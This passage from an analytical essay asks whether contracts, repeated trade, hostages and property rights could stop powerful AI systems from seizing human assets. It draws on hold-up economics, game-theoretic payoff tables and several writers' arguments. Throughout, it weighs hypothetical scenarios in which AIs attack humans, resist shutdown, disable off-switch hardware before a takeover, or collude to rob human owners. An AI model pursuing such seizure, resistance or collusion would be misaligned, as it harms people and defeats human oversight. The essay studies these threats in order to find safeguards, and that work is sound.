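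A machine that carried out the punishment automatically would avoid this problem. Software could hold the AI's assets and release them only when it records a payment, or hardware could stop the chips unless people regularly renewed a permission. Such a device can work without a judge, and the parties cannot negotiate a compromise with it. It can check only what it can measure, though, so it could confirm that a payment arrived but not that the AI had done its best work. It would also have to resist an AI that might understand it better than its designers did. An error could also trigger the punishment when nobody had broken the contract.

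Other AI systems might be able to understand and restrain a superintelligence where people could not. They would need about as much power as it has and a reason to act on behalf of a human creditor. If one system dominates, as Growiec and Prettner think possible, no other can restrain it. If several powerful systems remain, they could agree among themselves to ignore what they owe to people, and their ability to observe one another closely would make that agreement easier to keep. A human creditor would have to offer them more than the debtor could.

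*The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, a review, finds that legal enforcement plays only a limited part in many relationships, and that simple contracts often depend on reputation, repeated dealing and norms of reciprocity. With an AI, these can replace a court only if it still has something to gain from people's trust or has come to care about keeping its word. A developer might try to train an AI to keep its promises even when nobody could force it to, but checking whether the training had worked would be as hard as checking whether a model wants to repay its maker.

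## Agreements that no court can enforce

When a foreign company opens a copper mine, its partner is the host government, which also runs the courts. If the government takes the mine, the company has to ask that government's judges to give it back. Arbitrators abroad may award the company damages, but they cannot put it back in charge of the mine. An agreement between the company and the government therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, which means that each side keeps it because it is better off keeping it than breaking it. The company's position is the closest human precedent for that of someone who pays to build an AI that may one day be able to ignore the law.

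### A mine in someone else's country

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon described how deals between governments and foreign mining companies tend to go. Before the company builds anything, it can choose another country, so the government offers it low taxes and few restrictions. Once the company has dug the mine and found good ore, it can't move the mine, and the risk that justified the generous terms has passed. Local engineers also learn to run the mine. The government then raises taxes, demands a share or takes over the mine entirely. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*.

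In the year Vernon's book came out, Chile nationalised its largest copper mines, in which the American companies Anaconda and Kennecott held large stakes. It deducted what it called excess profits from the compensation, which left nothing to pay for the biggest mines. Counts by Stephen Kobrin and Michael Minor show that nationalisations in developing countries peaked at roughly 80 in 1975 and fell to only a handful a year by the early 1980s. The decline is weak evidence that governments became better at keeping promises. Governments may have learned that they needed foreign capital, but many had already taken the mines and oilfields they most wanted, and others had found that they could get much of the money through taxes.

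Factories that relied on a foreign parent for parts, new designs and customers were generally safer from seizure than mines. A government that seized such a factory could lose most of its value, because the parent could cut off all three.

Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out in 1994 what an agreement between a company and a government looks like if nobody can enforce it. The company invests little at first and more later. The government's income also comes late, because only money it still expects gives it a reason to keep the agreement.

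### When keeping an agreement pays

Suppose the stronger party can gain S, once, by seizing what its partner has invested, and that the partner will never deal with it again if it does. Let g be what the stronger party gains from each further round of dealing, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. By seizing, it gives up a gain worth δg in the next round, δ²g in the round after, and so on. These losses add up to δg/(1 − δ), so it keeps the agreement if

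S ≤ δg/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and g = 1, the limit is 9, so the stronger party will leave an investment alone if seizing it would bring in 9 or less. With δ = 0.5 the limit falls to 1, and with δ = 0.99 it rises to 99.

Under the formula, late payment helps because it gives the government more to lose. If a company pays the government 1 a year starting now, the payments are worth 10 in total at δ = 0.9, and the government always has 9 still to lose. The company could instead pay nothing for two years and then about 1.23 a year, which is also worth 10 today. The government would then have 10 to lose at the start and 11.1 from the second year on, so the company could safely add to the mine in the second year.

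The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. An AI might value next year at 99 per cent of this year but see a one-in-ten chance that its developer will replace it before then. Its δ is then 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, and the limit falls from 99 to about 8. Developers replace their models often, so even a very patient AI may have little to lose by breaking an agreement.

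Patience may also fail to protect an agreement if the seized asset keeps producing income. Suppose an AI could seize a data centre and earn f from it in every round, starting now. That income is worth f/(1 − δ), so the AI keeps the agreement only if f is no more than δg. A more patient AI places a higher value on both the stolen income and the trade. If f is 2 and g is 1, no amount of patience protects the data centre. The same is true of a mine that a government could seize and run as well as the company did.

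The threat to stop dealing also has to be believable. A party that cheats one partner can often keep dealing with others, and eventually even the victim may do better by coming back. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether reputation could replace contracts between people and AIs. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that trade between strangers needs courts. An AI that deals with millions of people is closer to a stranger, unless those people hear about its conduct and agree to stop dealing with it.

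The investor can sometimes raise the limit by investing more. *Investing in a Relationship*, an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, studies a principal who invests before a repeated relationship with an agent who may later take the returns by bargaining. It finds that informal agreements can then lead to more investment than formal contracts, provided both sides can observe the returns, because a more valuable relationship gives each side more reason to behave well. In the formula, an investment that raises g from 1 to 1.5 raises the limit from 9 to 13.5. This helps only if the investment raises S by less than 4.5, and training that makes an AI more useful may also make it much better at seizing things.

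### Paying in stages

In the running example, the supplier spends 8 to adapt a component, which adds 12 to its value, and the buyer then names the price. If the supplier can instead do the work in four steps that each cost 2 and add 3, and the buyer pays for each step before the supplier starts the next, the supplier can lose at most 2 instead of 8.

Paying for work step by step fails if the buyer and supplier both know that the fourth step is the last. Once the supplier has finished it, the buyer loses nothing by refusing to pay, so the supplier won't take that step. The third step then becomes the last, and the buyer has no reason to pay for it either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the supplier never begins.

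Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, avoid this by having no last step. The supplier makes a series of ever smaller investments, and the buyer repays each one because it would otherwise lose the rest. Suppose the supplier spends 2, then 1.5, then 1.125, with each step three quarters the size of the one before, for a total of 8. After the first step, the buyer could save 2 by refusing to pay, but it would lose the remaining steps, which would add 9 to the unit's value and cost the buyer 6. It would be giving up 3 to save 2, so it pays. Both numbers shrink by a quarter with each step, so refusing never becomes worthwhile. Even if the buyer discounts each step at δ = 0.9, it would still give up slightly more than 2 by refusing the first payment.

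Real projects don't have infinitely many steps, but the parties only need to be unsure which step will be the last. Pitchford and Snyder point to job order contracting, in which a customer gives a contractor a stream of small jobs. Writers on procurement had already suggested that this could encourage good work without a detailed contract.

Che and Sákovics show how a supplier can be led to invest without reducing its exposure to hold-up. In the version of the example where the two sides split the proceeds evenly, a supplier with a single chance to invest prefers to sell a plain unit for 5, because adapting it would leave only 11 − 8 = 3. Now suppose that a supplier who hasn't adapted the unit today can do so tomorrow, and the buyer expects it to. The buyer will not pay 5 for a plain unit if waiting a day would bring it 11. Together they would have 11 + 3 = 14 tomorrow instead of 10 today,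 so they will not trade a plain unit as long as a payoff tomorrow is worth at least 71 per cent of the same payoff today. If the supplier holds back, it will get the same 3 a day later, so it may as well adapt the unit now.

This works only if the supplier's share covers its cost. If the buyer can set the price, the supplier expects no return and won't invest, however patient both are. Gradual investment is designed for this case, so it is the more relevant remedy when an AI is much stronger than its creators.

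Spending on AI already comes in stages, since developers build one data centre and train one model at a time and can stop if a model is no longer useful. But in the example, the buyer can withhold only the latest payment and cannot take back earlier ones. An AI that could seize property would put at risk everything people had built so far, and each stage of training would make it more able to seize it.

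### Hostages

The weaker side can also ask for a pledge, something it can keep or destroy if the stronger side breaks its word. In a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*, Oliver Williamson compared such pledges in business to the hostages that rulers once exchanged. A buyer that promises 9 for an adapted component saves 9 by breaking the promise. If it has first handed the supplier something it values at 10, it does better to pay and get the pledge back.

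The supplier might be tempted to keep the buyer's pledge whatever the buyer does. A good hostage is therefore worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it. In Williamson's illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the ugly one, since the other ruler is less likely to want to keep her.

If H is what the stronger party would lose with the hostage, the condition becomes S − H ≤ δg/(1 − δ). If the right side is 9, a hostage worth 6 protects an investment that the stronger party would gain 15 by seizing. Unlike the value of future trade, a hostage can deter even a partner who doesn't care about the future, provided the loss is immediate.

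An AI would have difficulty giving a hostage. A copy of its weights wouldn't work if it kept another copy, nor would money in a bank account if it could break into the bank. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs tried to take over. They expect this to hurt AIs badly and people only modestly, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. The difference in harm would shrink as people came to rely on AI for medicine, power grids and food supply. The system would also have to work after people had lost control of nearly everything else, and the AI would have a strong reason to disable it before attempting a takeover.

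### Small trades in place of a peace treaty

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein apply the logic of repeated dealing to people and AIs as groups. They consider AIs that are partly misaligned, can reason about what others will do, and have "moderate power", meaning that people cannot reliably control the AIs and the AIs cannot be sure of defeating people.

Under current law, a developer can switch off or retrain any model it owns, and it has good commercial reasons to do so if the model pursues goals of its own. A model that resisted would face the police and perhaps the army as well as the company. It therefore has reason to disable everyone who might intervene, and people who see this have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

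| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If both attack, each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it could have had in peace. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two parties acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

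Threatening to punish the AIs adds no deterrence, because they already expect people to shut them down. A treaty would not work either, since no court would be left to hear the case if one side destroyed the other.

They also consider giving AIs only basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. These could keep the peace if they left a working AI with more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back and its owners with more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. With 5,000 to divide, giving the AI 1,500 and its owners 3,500 meets both conditions. But if a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to meet both. People would also be tempted to withdraw such protections, because everything they gave the AIs would come out of their own share.

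Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If either side broke the contract, the other could sue for damages instead of going to war. In their illustration, a buyer pays 3 for something worth 6 to it and 1 to the seller, and each side ends the round with 3. They can trade again the next day, whereas an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 rounds, trade has brought each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

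The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that including it would generally just require more rounds, but that is true only if the parties are very patient. If each round is worth 3, and δ is the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ). This exceeds the 5,000 from a takeover only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, it is 300. An AI that trades with people every day could value next year about 20 per cent less than this year and still prefer trade, but one that trades once a year would have to value the two years almost equally. The argument therefore depends on how much trade takes place in a year compared with what a takeover would bring. Without discounting, daily trade would match the 5,000 in about four and a half years.

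A second difficulty arises at the end of the relationship. In the appendix to their article, Salib and Goldstein give a three-round example in which each round of cooperation yields 4 and a successful attack yields 10. The two sides cooperate because doing so throughout yields 12. But the example gives an attacker a total of 10 even if it attacks in the third round, after gaining 8 from the first two. If it kept those gains, its total would be 18, more than the 12 from cooperating. Each side would then attack in the last round, and cooperation would unravel as it did in the supplier's four steps. The example works if a war would destroy everything the attacker had gained, but Salib and Goldstein don't argue that it would. They do say elsewhere in the article that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds.

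The same is true in the main model. An AI deciding whether to attack after 1,667 rounds should compare the gain from attacking with the value of future trade, because it already has its profits from earlier rounds. Those rounds have also made people richer, so there is more to take. Trade stays safe only if the value of future trade grows at least as fast as the wealth the AI could take.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If lasting trade were worth 10,000 to each side, an AI would choose it if it thought people were at least 17 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 50 per cent if trade is worth 6,000 and to 91 per cent if it is worth 5,100, so trade that is only slightly better than war is a poor guarantee of peace. Salib and Goldstein propose granting the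 rights early, while AIs are still weak. People would then be giving up some of the profit from AIs they could simply control, which would show that they meant to cooperate.

They support the argument with studies of trade and peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In an experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. The experiment is good evidence that financial interests can change political attitudes, but it did not measure violence. In both cases, the two groups needed roughly the same things to live and neither could do all of the other's work, which may not be true of people and AIs.

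Salib's own example in the interview comes closer to matching the difference in power. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military opposition, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. He attributes this to the cost of a seizure and the value of continued trade. But voters, allies and laws might also restrain the United States, so the example does not show that trade alone would prevent a seizure.

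### Taking away people's defences one at a time

Thompson lets his zinc-seeking AI either buy the zinc or steal it, and then removes people's defences step by step.

At first, people can still punish theft, and they will if letting it go would harm them more than punishing it would. The AI knows this, so it buys the zinc. By the same reasoning, people in the model will let small thefts pass, so a patient AI could take a little at a time, always too little to be worth punishing.

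Next, Thompson assumes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI never pays for zinc in this version, because taking it is cheaper, but it may take only part of the zinc so that people stay. Suppose it gains 10 by taking everything today, 4 in each round by taking part, and 2 in each round after people have left. If it takes everything, it gains 10 − 4 = 6 more today but loses 4 − 2 = 2 in every later round. By the formula from the mining example, with S = 6 and g = 2, the AI restrains itself if δ is at least 0.75.

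Thompson then considers an AI with no rivals, which leaves people nowhere else to go. They would still produce less if the AI took everything, so it does better to tax them and leave them enough to keep working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has reason to keep it productive. As before, the argument depends on the AI being patient, which Thompson expects because an AI has no natural lifespan. He also thinks it might bind itself to a fixed tax, since people who trusted the limit would produce more.

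In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to protect future production. People respond by producing only what they need to live. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if it values future gains enough. Suppose the zinc is worth 5 to the AI on delivery, and the AI could gain 3 now by spending its effort elsewhere. It will pay if it values a gain at delivery at least 60 per cent as much as the same gain today. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

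| What people can still do | What the AI does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishment costs people less than the theft |
| Move to a rival AI | Takes part of the zinc | The AI is patient and the rival takes less |
| Produce less after a theft | Taxes the zinc | The AI is patient |
| Refuse to produce before payment | Pays in advance | The AI is somewhat patient and cannot force people to work |

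Paying in advance reverses the hold-up problem, because the AI then has to rely on people to deliver. In Thompson's model they do deliver, since the AI would otherwise take what little they have. But if the AI paid in machines or money, it could take those back once it had its zinc. Advance payment protects people best when the AI cannot take it back, as with a medical treatment or a piece of knowledge.

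Thompson describes the last version as the worst for people, but by his own payoffs they do better in it than under the tax. This is because they can refuse to work in the last version, while under the tax they have no choices to make. An AI strong enough to trap people could probably also force them to work by threatening them. Thompson accepts that the logic of the tax extends to slavery. A patient owner would give its workers food, education and medical care to the extent that these raised their output, which guarantees them little and leaves out people who cannot work.

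Refusing to produce also protects only future output. People have already built the data centres, power stations and factories that a powerful AI might want most, so they cannot withhold them, and the argument from unmined zinc gives the AI no reason to pay for them.

### A sudden jump in capability

The condition S ≤ δg/(1 − δ) can hold for years and then suddenly fail. An AI might gain 5 by seizing people's assets today, net of the damage and the risk of defeat, but 50 after a jump in its abilities. If the right-hand side is 9, the AI keeps the agreement until the jump and then breaks it. People could learn nothing from its earlier good behaviour about how it would behave after the jump.

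If both sides expect the jump, people have reason to act while they still can. This is the problem of shifting power. When Filan raised it, Salib agreed that a predictable future conflict brings itself forward to the present. He said people should be "medium worried" about this.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade gives an all-powerful AI no reason for restraint, but they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to apply. It would need to win a war with almost no losses and before people could destroy what it wanted. They also accept that property rights could help a moderately powerful AI become that powerful, by letting it buy computing power or weapons. People might then lose a later war they could have won earlier.

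They answer this by attaching duties to the rights. An AI could keep its property only if it did not improve itself without human oversight, buy weapons or seek political influence. It would also have to keep records of how it used computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation had moved the AI towards becoming ungovernable, since it might cause no immediate harm. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely and any broad right to privacy. They recommend better human defences, and note that even an unreliable off switch would make an attack riskier.

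These duties could slow an AI that was gathering power gradually and visibly. They would do less about a sudden jump, because a penalty works only if it comes while it can still hurt the AI. If the jump comes from a developer training a much stronger successor, the older AI would have broken no rule, and people would be dealing with a new AI that had never agreed to anything. The duties would therefore have to apply to developers as well.

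Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. The three safeguards are less reassuring because two of them could fail together. An AI that suddenly pulled far ahead would escape punishment and outgrow its rivals at the same moment, leaving its patience as the only safeguard. Patience protects people only while the AI gains more from their work than it could by doing without them.

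### When human work loses its value

Both models assume that people will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein defend this with the theory of *comparative advantage*, which economists use to explain why a country can gain from trade even if it is worse than other countries at making everything. In their example, a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour. An accountant who charges $300 an hour would need an hour. The lawyer should pay the accountant $300, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

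An AI could be in the lawyer's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to find prime numbers and is short of chips. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but that would take computing time away from finding primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so it hires them. The more valuable the AI's time becomes, the more it gains from handing over the routine work. Thompson makes the same assumption in a footnote, where people mine zinc so that the AI can work on harder problems.

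Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the argument fails if the AI is instead short of energy. Suppose a person's work is worth 3 to the AI, but the energy that keeps the person alive would let the AI produce 5. If the person is there anyway, the AI gains by hiring them, but it would gain more by taking the energy and letting them die. The same could be true of land or anything else that people need and an AI could use. Salib and Goldstein hope that a powerful AI would end the energy shortage, for example by developing fusion power, and would then be short only of chips.

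In Thompson's model, the AI taxes people rather than robbing them because the tax brings in 4 each round, while it would get only 2 in each round after a robbery. If robots could run the mines and bring in 6, the AI would do better to take everything, and greater patience would only strengthen its reasons to do so. This is the same situation as the data centre that keeps earning money after someone has seized it.

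Filan raised two practical objections. The first was that although comparative advantage guarantees that some wage would suit both sides, that wage could be too low to live on. The second was that explaining a job to people might take a far more intelligent AI more effort than doing the job itself. Salib agreed that both could happen and called for more research on when they would. He added that competition could push wages almost to zero if far more people could do the work than AIs needed.

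A gradual decline in the value of trade can be as dangerous as a sudden one. Suppose g starts at 1 and falls by a fifth in every round, with δ = 0.9. At the start, future trade is worth 2.57, instead of the 9 it would be worth if g stayed at 1. If the AI could gain 2 by seizing people's assets, the agreement looks safe at first and also a round later, when future trade is worth 2.06. After two rounds, future trade is worth only 1.65. Everyone can foresee this, so people have reason to withdraw their assets or strike before then, and the AI has reason to act before they do.

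The future was also worth less at each step for the supplier in Pitchford and Snyder's model, but the supplier stayed safe because it put less at risk each time. People cannot put their land, power stations and lives at risk in smaller and smaller amounts.

Salib replied that neither side may be able to tell when trade will stop being worthwhile, and that cooperation can continue as long as both think it might go on indefinitely. This uncertainty prevents the agreement from unravelling from a known last round, but there can still be a last round. If human work has a 10 per cent chance of losing its value in each round, trade lasts ten rounds on average, and when it ends the AI has no further reason to keep the agreement. Salib hopes that people would use the time to shape what comes next, for example by making slower AI progress a condition of the AIs' rights. He and Goldstein also suggest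 a rule against AIs improving at certain tasks in which people still have an advantage. They expect AIs to invest in technology that lets people do new kinds of valuable work, perhaps including brain-computer interfaces.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way. But they can pay only if they own something the AI wants, and the AI may be able to take that without a deal.

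## Whether AIs would keep honouring human property

People with nothing left to sell might still keep what they own if AIs need property law to deal with one another. An AI would then leave a person's house and shares alone for the same reason it leaves another AI's data centre alone. Human owners could live off rents and dividends long after human work had lost its value. Salib and Goldstein base their hopes for peace on continuing trade between people and AIs, but this argument doesn't depend on such trade.

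### A country to retire to

The economist Robin Hanson put forward an early version of this argument in 2009. He compared deciding what kind of robots to want with choosing a country to move to. Someone who still works looks for a place that values their skills, while someone about to retire has few skills to offer and looks mainly for low prices and protection from theft. Hanson argued that people will be like the retiree once robots are far more capable than they are. People should then care less about whether robots share their values than about whether robots keep the peace with them under the same law that robots use among themselves.

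Real retirees are safe partly because they vote, their children would object if anyone robbed them, and nearly every worker expects to retire one day. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of their safety comes from the law alone, or why the powerful would obey the law when the people they could rob cannot force them to.

### Why the strong keep the law

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, tried to explain this. Without law, the strongest group takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. Law ends this by committing a large majority to side with whoever is attacked. A robber then has to fight the majority as well as the victim, so the victim's weakness matters little.

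Anyone who wants to rob a minority must first win over those who hold most of the world's power without being reported. Suppose each AI that the plotters approach has a 5 per cent chance of reporting them. A plot that needs 50 recruits has about an 8 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs three has about an 86 per cent chance. Even if the plot succeeded, its members would worry, because they would now belong to a smaller group that had just shown how to rob a minority.

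Neither deterrent depends on human nature. Grace acknowledged that people also obey the law out of compassion and conformity, which AIs might lack. She suggested looking at how societies treat criminals and hated minorities, whom few people would mind robbing. Her impression was that the law still protects such groups considerably, but she had not studied the question in depth.

The number of independent decision-makers is what matters on this account. If three companies' models held most of the world's power, and all the copies of each model acted alike, a plot would need only three members.

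### The fear of being next

Guive extends the argument to an economy in which human work is worthless. His main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. He accepts that this doesn't happen partly because other Americans care about Alaskans. But he thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less.

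The Alaska case is a thought experiment in which affection, shared citizenship and fear for one's own property all favour the same outcome. Guive's evidence comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized factories and farm produce between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But Russia was also in a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who did the work. The collapse is therefore weak evidence of how much economic damage would follow from taking property from owners who produce nothing.

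In *48*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan objected to Guive that AIs could agree to rob only those who do no useful work, which would give working AIs no reason to worry. Guive replied that better models will eventually make today's working AIs obsolete. He said these AIs will then live off their savings, as people do, so they have reason to oppose a rule that allows robbing those who do no useful work.

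Filan pointed out that the best AIs might never become obsolete. Guive answered that they would still employ weaker AIs, which might stop working or demand higher pay if they saw humans robbed. Filan suggested that the strong AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Guive replied that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple work, so the strong AIs would have to build them again. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because a strong AI could build new workers that had no wish to save or own things, and so no reason to strike.

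How much fear it takes to protect people depends on how much they own. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − h). Let q be the added chance that an AI will later lose everything because of the precedent. Leaving aside the cost of the robbery itself, it pays if

(1 − q)/(1 − h) > 1, or more simply q < h.

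If people own half of all wealth, AIs gain from robbing them unless the precedent adds at least a 50 per cent chance of ruin. If people own 2 per cent, an added risk of 2 per cent is enough to deter the AIs. People therefore become safer as the AIs' share of wealth grows, and Guive expects AIs to own most property eventually whatever people do. The dangerous time is early on, when people own nearly everything. An AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose, however high the added risk, so Guive wants AIs to have property rights.

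### When robbers can safely stop

The size of q depends on whether the AIs could rob people and then stop. Suppose that any group with more than half of the power can take everything from the rest, leaving them powerless, and that everyone knows how strong everyone else is.

| Power of people | Power of each AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 and 8 | Nobody robs anybody |
| 1 | 6 and 8 | The AI with 8 robs everybody |
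| 1 | 6, 8 and 10 | The three AIs rob people and stop there |

Suppose people have a power of 4 and two AIs have 6 and 8. People are safe, even though the AIs could rob them together, because the weaker AI refuses to join in. The stronger AI would then rob it, which is the fear Guive describes. But if people's power falls to 1, the AI with 8 is stronger than everyone else combined.

Adding a third AI with a power of 10 means that no AI can win alone, but it does not protect people from robbery. The three AIs can rob them without starting a chain of robberies. If two of the AIs then robbed the third, the stronger of the two would go on to rob its partner, so the weaker one would not take part.

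Under these rules, people too weak to affect any balance of power are never safe. If the AIs are stable among themselves, they can rob people at no risk. If they are not, some smaller group of AIs will take everything, including what people own.

Economists have studied similar games in more general form. In *Pillage and property* (2006), a coalition that robs a weaker one always succeeds and loses nothing by it, so property survives only through a balance of power. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) reports that this balance is usually too delicate to support every efficient division of property, although in many cases all of them count as stable under a broader definition.

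The example in the table leaves out the uncertainty that Guive relies on most. An AI with a power of 10 today may be the weak party once developers release better models, so it has reason to want a rule that protects weak owners. But this would help humans only if the AI could not get the same protection from a rule that excluded them.

### A rule that protects only AIs

A reader's reply to *On owning galaxies*, an essay about whether AI shares could one day buy galaxies, defends property with an idea from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Animals that let the first arrival keep a prize can do better than animals that always fight or always give way. Wolf packs, for example, keep closely to their own territories.

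Suppose two equally strong AIs meet over a machine worth 10, and the loser of a fight is worse off by 30. If the owner always fights and the other always withdraws, each AI gets the machine half the time and averages 5. An AI that fights every time gets 10 when it is the owner. When it is the intruder, it has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, which averages −10. Its average across both roles is 0, so it does better to respect ownership.

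AIs could keep the peace by respecting only owners that are AIs, although the reader infers that an AI that violated human property rights might damage the convention for AIs too, or lead other AIs to turn on it. Disputes between AIs would have exactly the same payoffs under this narrower rule, and AIs could take human property as well, since people could not make them lose 30 over it.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could take human property and still trust one another. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he also robs his neighbours. The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. Nobody could predict exactly how that arrangement would end, but few would expect the mice to keep control.

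Guive replies that people, unlike hens and mice, can understand an offer. He borrows an example from Grace, who noted that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if anyone could explain the job to them. People would also have been part of the property system before AIs joined it. An ice cream seller on a beach understands little of how Amazon works, yet Amazon does not rob him. The example shows that law can protect the less sophisticated party, but a state stronger than Amazon enforces the law that protects the seller.

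Filan answered that pigs seem to understand that they don't want to die, and people kill them without worrying about the example this sets for AIs. Guive said that animals don't respect the rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered how AIs might one day treat them. Filan replied that even people who work on AI risk are mostly not vegetarian. This is only an impression of one group, but it bears directly on whether the strong spare the weak because someone stronger may come later.

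### The Cherokees and the Tasmanians

Guive's historical cases give better evidence about whose property people have respected. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which he thought would let them live on much less land and give up the rest. The Cherokees took up this kind of farming and adopted a government similar to the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway. Andrew Jackson's administration then broke the treaties with the Cherokees and removed them to what is now Oklahoma.

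Guive thinks removing the Cherokees was irrational even from a selfish standpoint, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and the wars that followed were costly. That may be true, but the removal did not make white Americans fear for their own farms. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and they went on buying and improving land. The racial line was clear enough that the government could rob people on one side without alarming those on the other. The Cherokees had treaties, farms and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour, but joining the stronger party's legal system did not save them.

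Such lines do sometimes move. Guive cites the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler but turned against him when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. An AI might fear something similar, but the Cherokee case shows that it need not.

Guive accepts that total seizure probably did serve the conquerors' interests in Tasmania. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years before Europeans arrived around 1800, and its small population had lost many technologies. The Europeans found no authority they could negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a brief colonial war and moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where most died. Some Tasmanians have descendants today.

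He concludes that people are in most danger if they suddenly encounter a powerful society of AIs outside their legal system. He notes that most conquerors took less. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands until 1948. The adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols to tax Chinese farmers instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. But these conquerors needed local people to grow food, pay taxes or keep order, so owners who contribute nothing have little reason to expect the same restraint.

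People could try to make the division between AIs and humans less sharp. Grace recommended a wide variety of robots and mixtures of robots and humans, and warned against giving people and robots separate laws. Guive adds that denying AIs all rights would divide the world into AIs and humans, and that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. This argument for giving AIs property is stronger than the one based on AIs' fear of being next, because it does not depend on AIs worrying about their own obsolescence.

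### AIs that do not need the convention

AIs may have better ways to judge whether they can trust one another than watching how each treats humans. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It suggests that they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a successor that represented them all. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. If an AI could prove to other AIs that it would never rob them, they would not be alarmed if it robbed humans, and q would be zero.

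Guive doubts that AIs will coordinate this well. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree because they hide their strength or cannot commit to future actions. Neural networks are hard to understand, even for the AIs that run on them. If several parties built an AI to enforce a treaty, one of them might hide a back door in it. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs would act as a single agent, but they would need much less coordination to leave people out, since they would only have to agree on who counts as an owner.

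Guive accepts that the argument fails completely if a single AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10 per cent. The estimate depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress can keep accelerating if that number is above one, but fizzles out if it is below one. Guive thinks there is about an even chance that the number has recently been above one for AI. His estimate for a runaway improvement is lower because a rapid jump would leave no time to build more chips, and AIs would have to produce all their own data.

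He also tells Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be roughly 5–10 per cent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

### Losing ground without a robbery

Human owners could also lose their position without anyone breaking the law. The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares them to the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years the aristocrats had little or no influence, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

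The most valuable capital shifted from land to factories and railways, which newcomers often built up from small loans. Landowners could have invested in these businesses, but they could not easily tell which would succeed, and many of the businesses grew by reinvesting their own profits. Landowners also could not capture all the gains through rent, because they did not know how much a factory could earn on a given site. Those who bought shares left day-to-day control to managers. In an AI economy the managers would be AIs, and human shareholders might not understand what the AIs were doing.

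Small losses add up. If 1 per cent of the owners' share of the economy passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the owners have about half of their original share after 69 rounds. If half passes each time, they have less than 1 per cent of it after seven. Millidge thinks existing owners captured well under 99 per cent of new wealth in the Industrial Revolution, and probably less than half.

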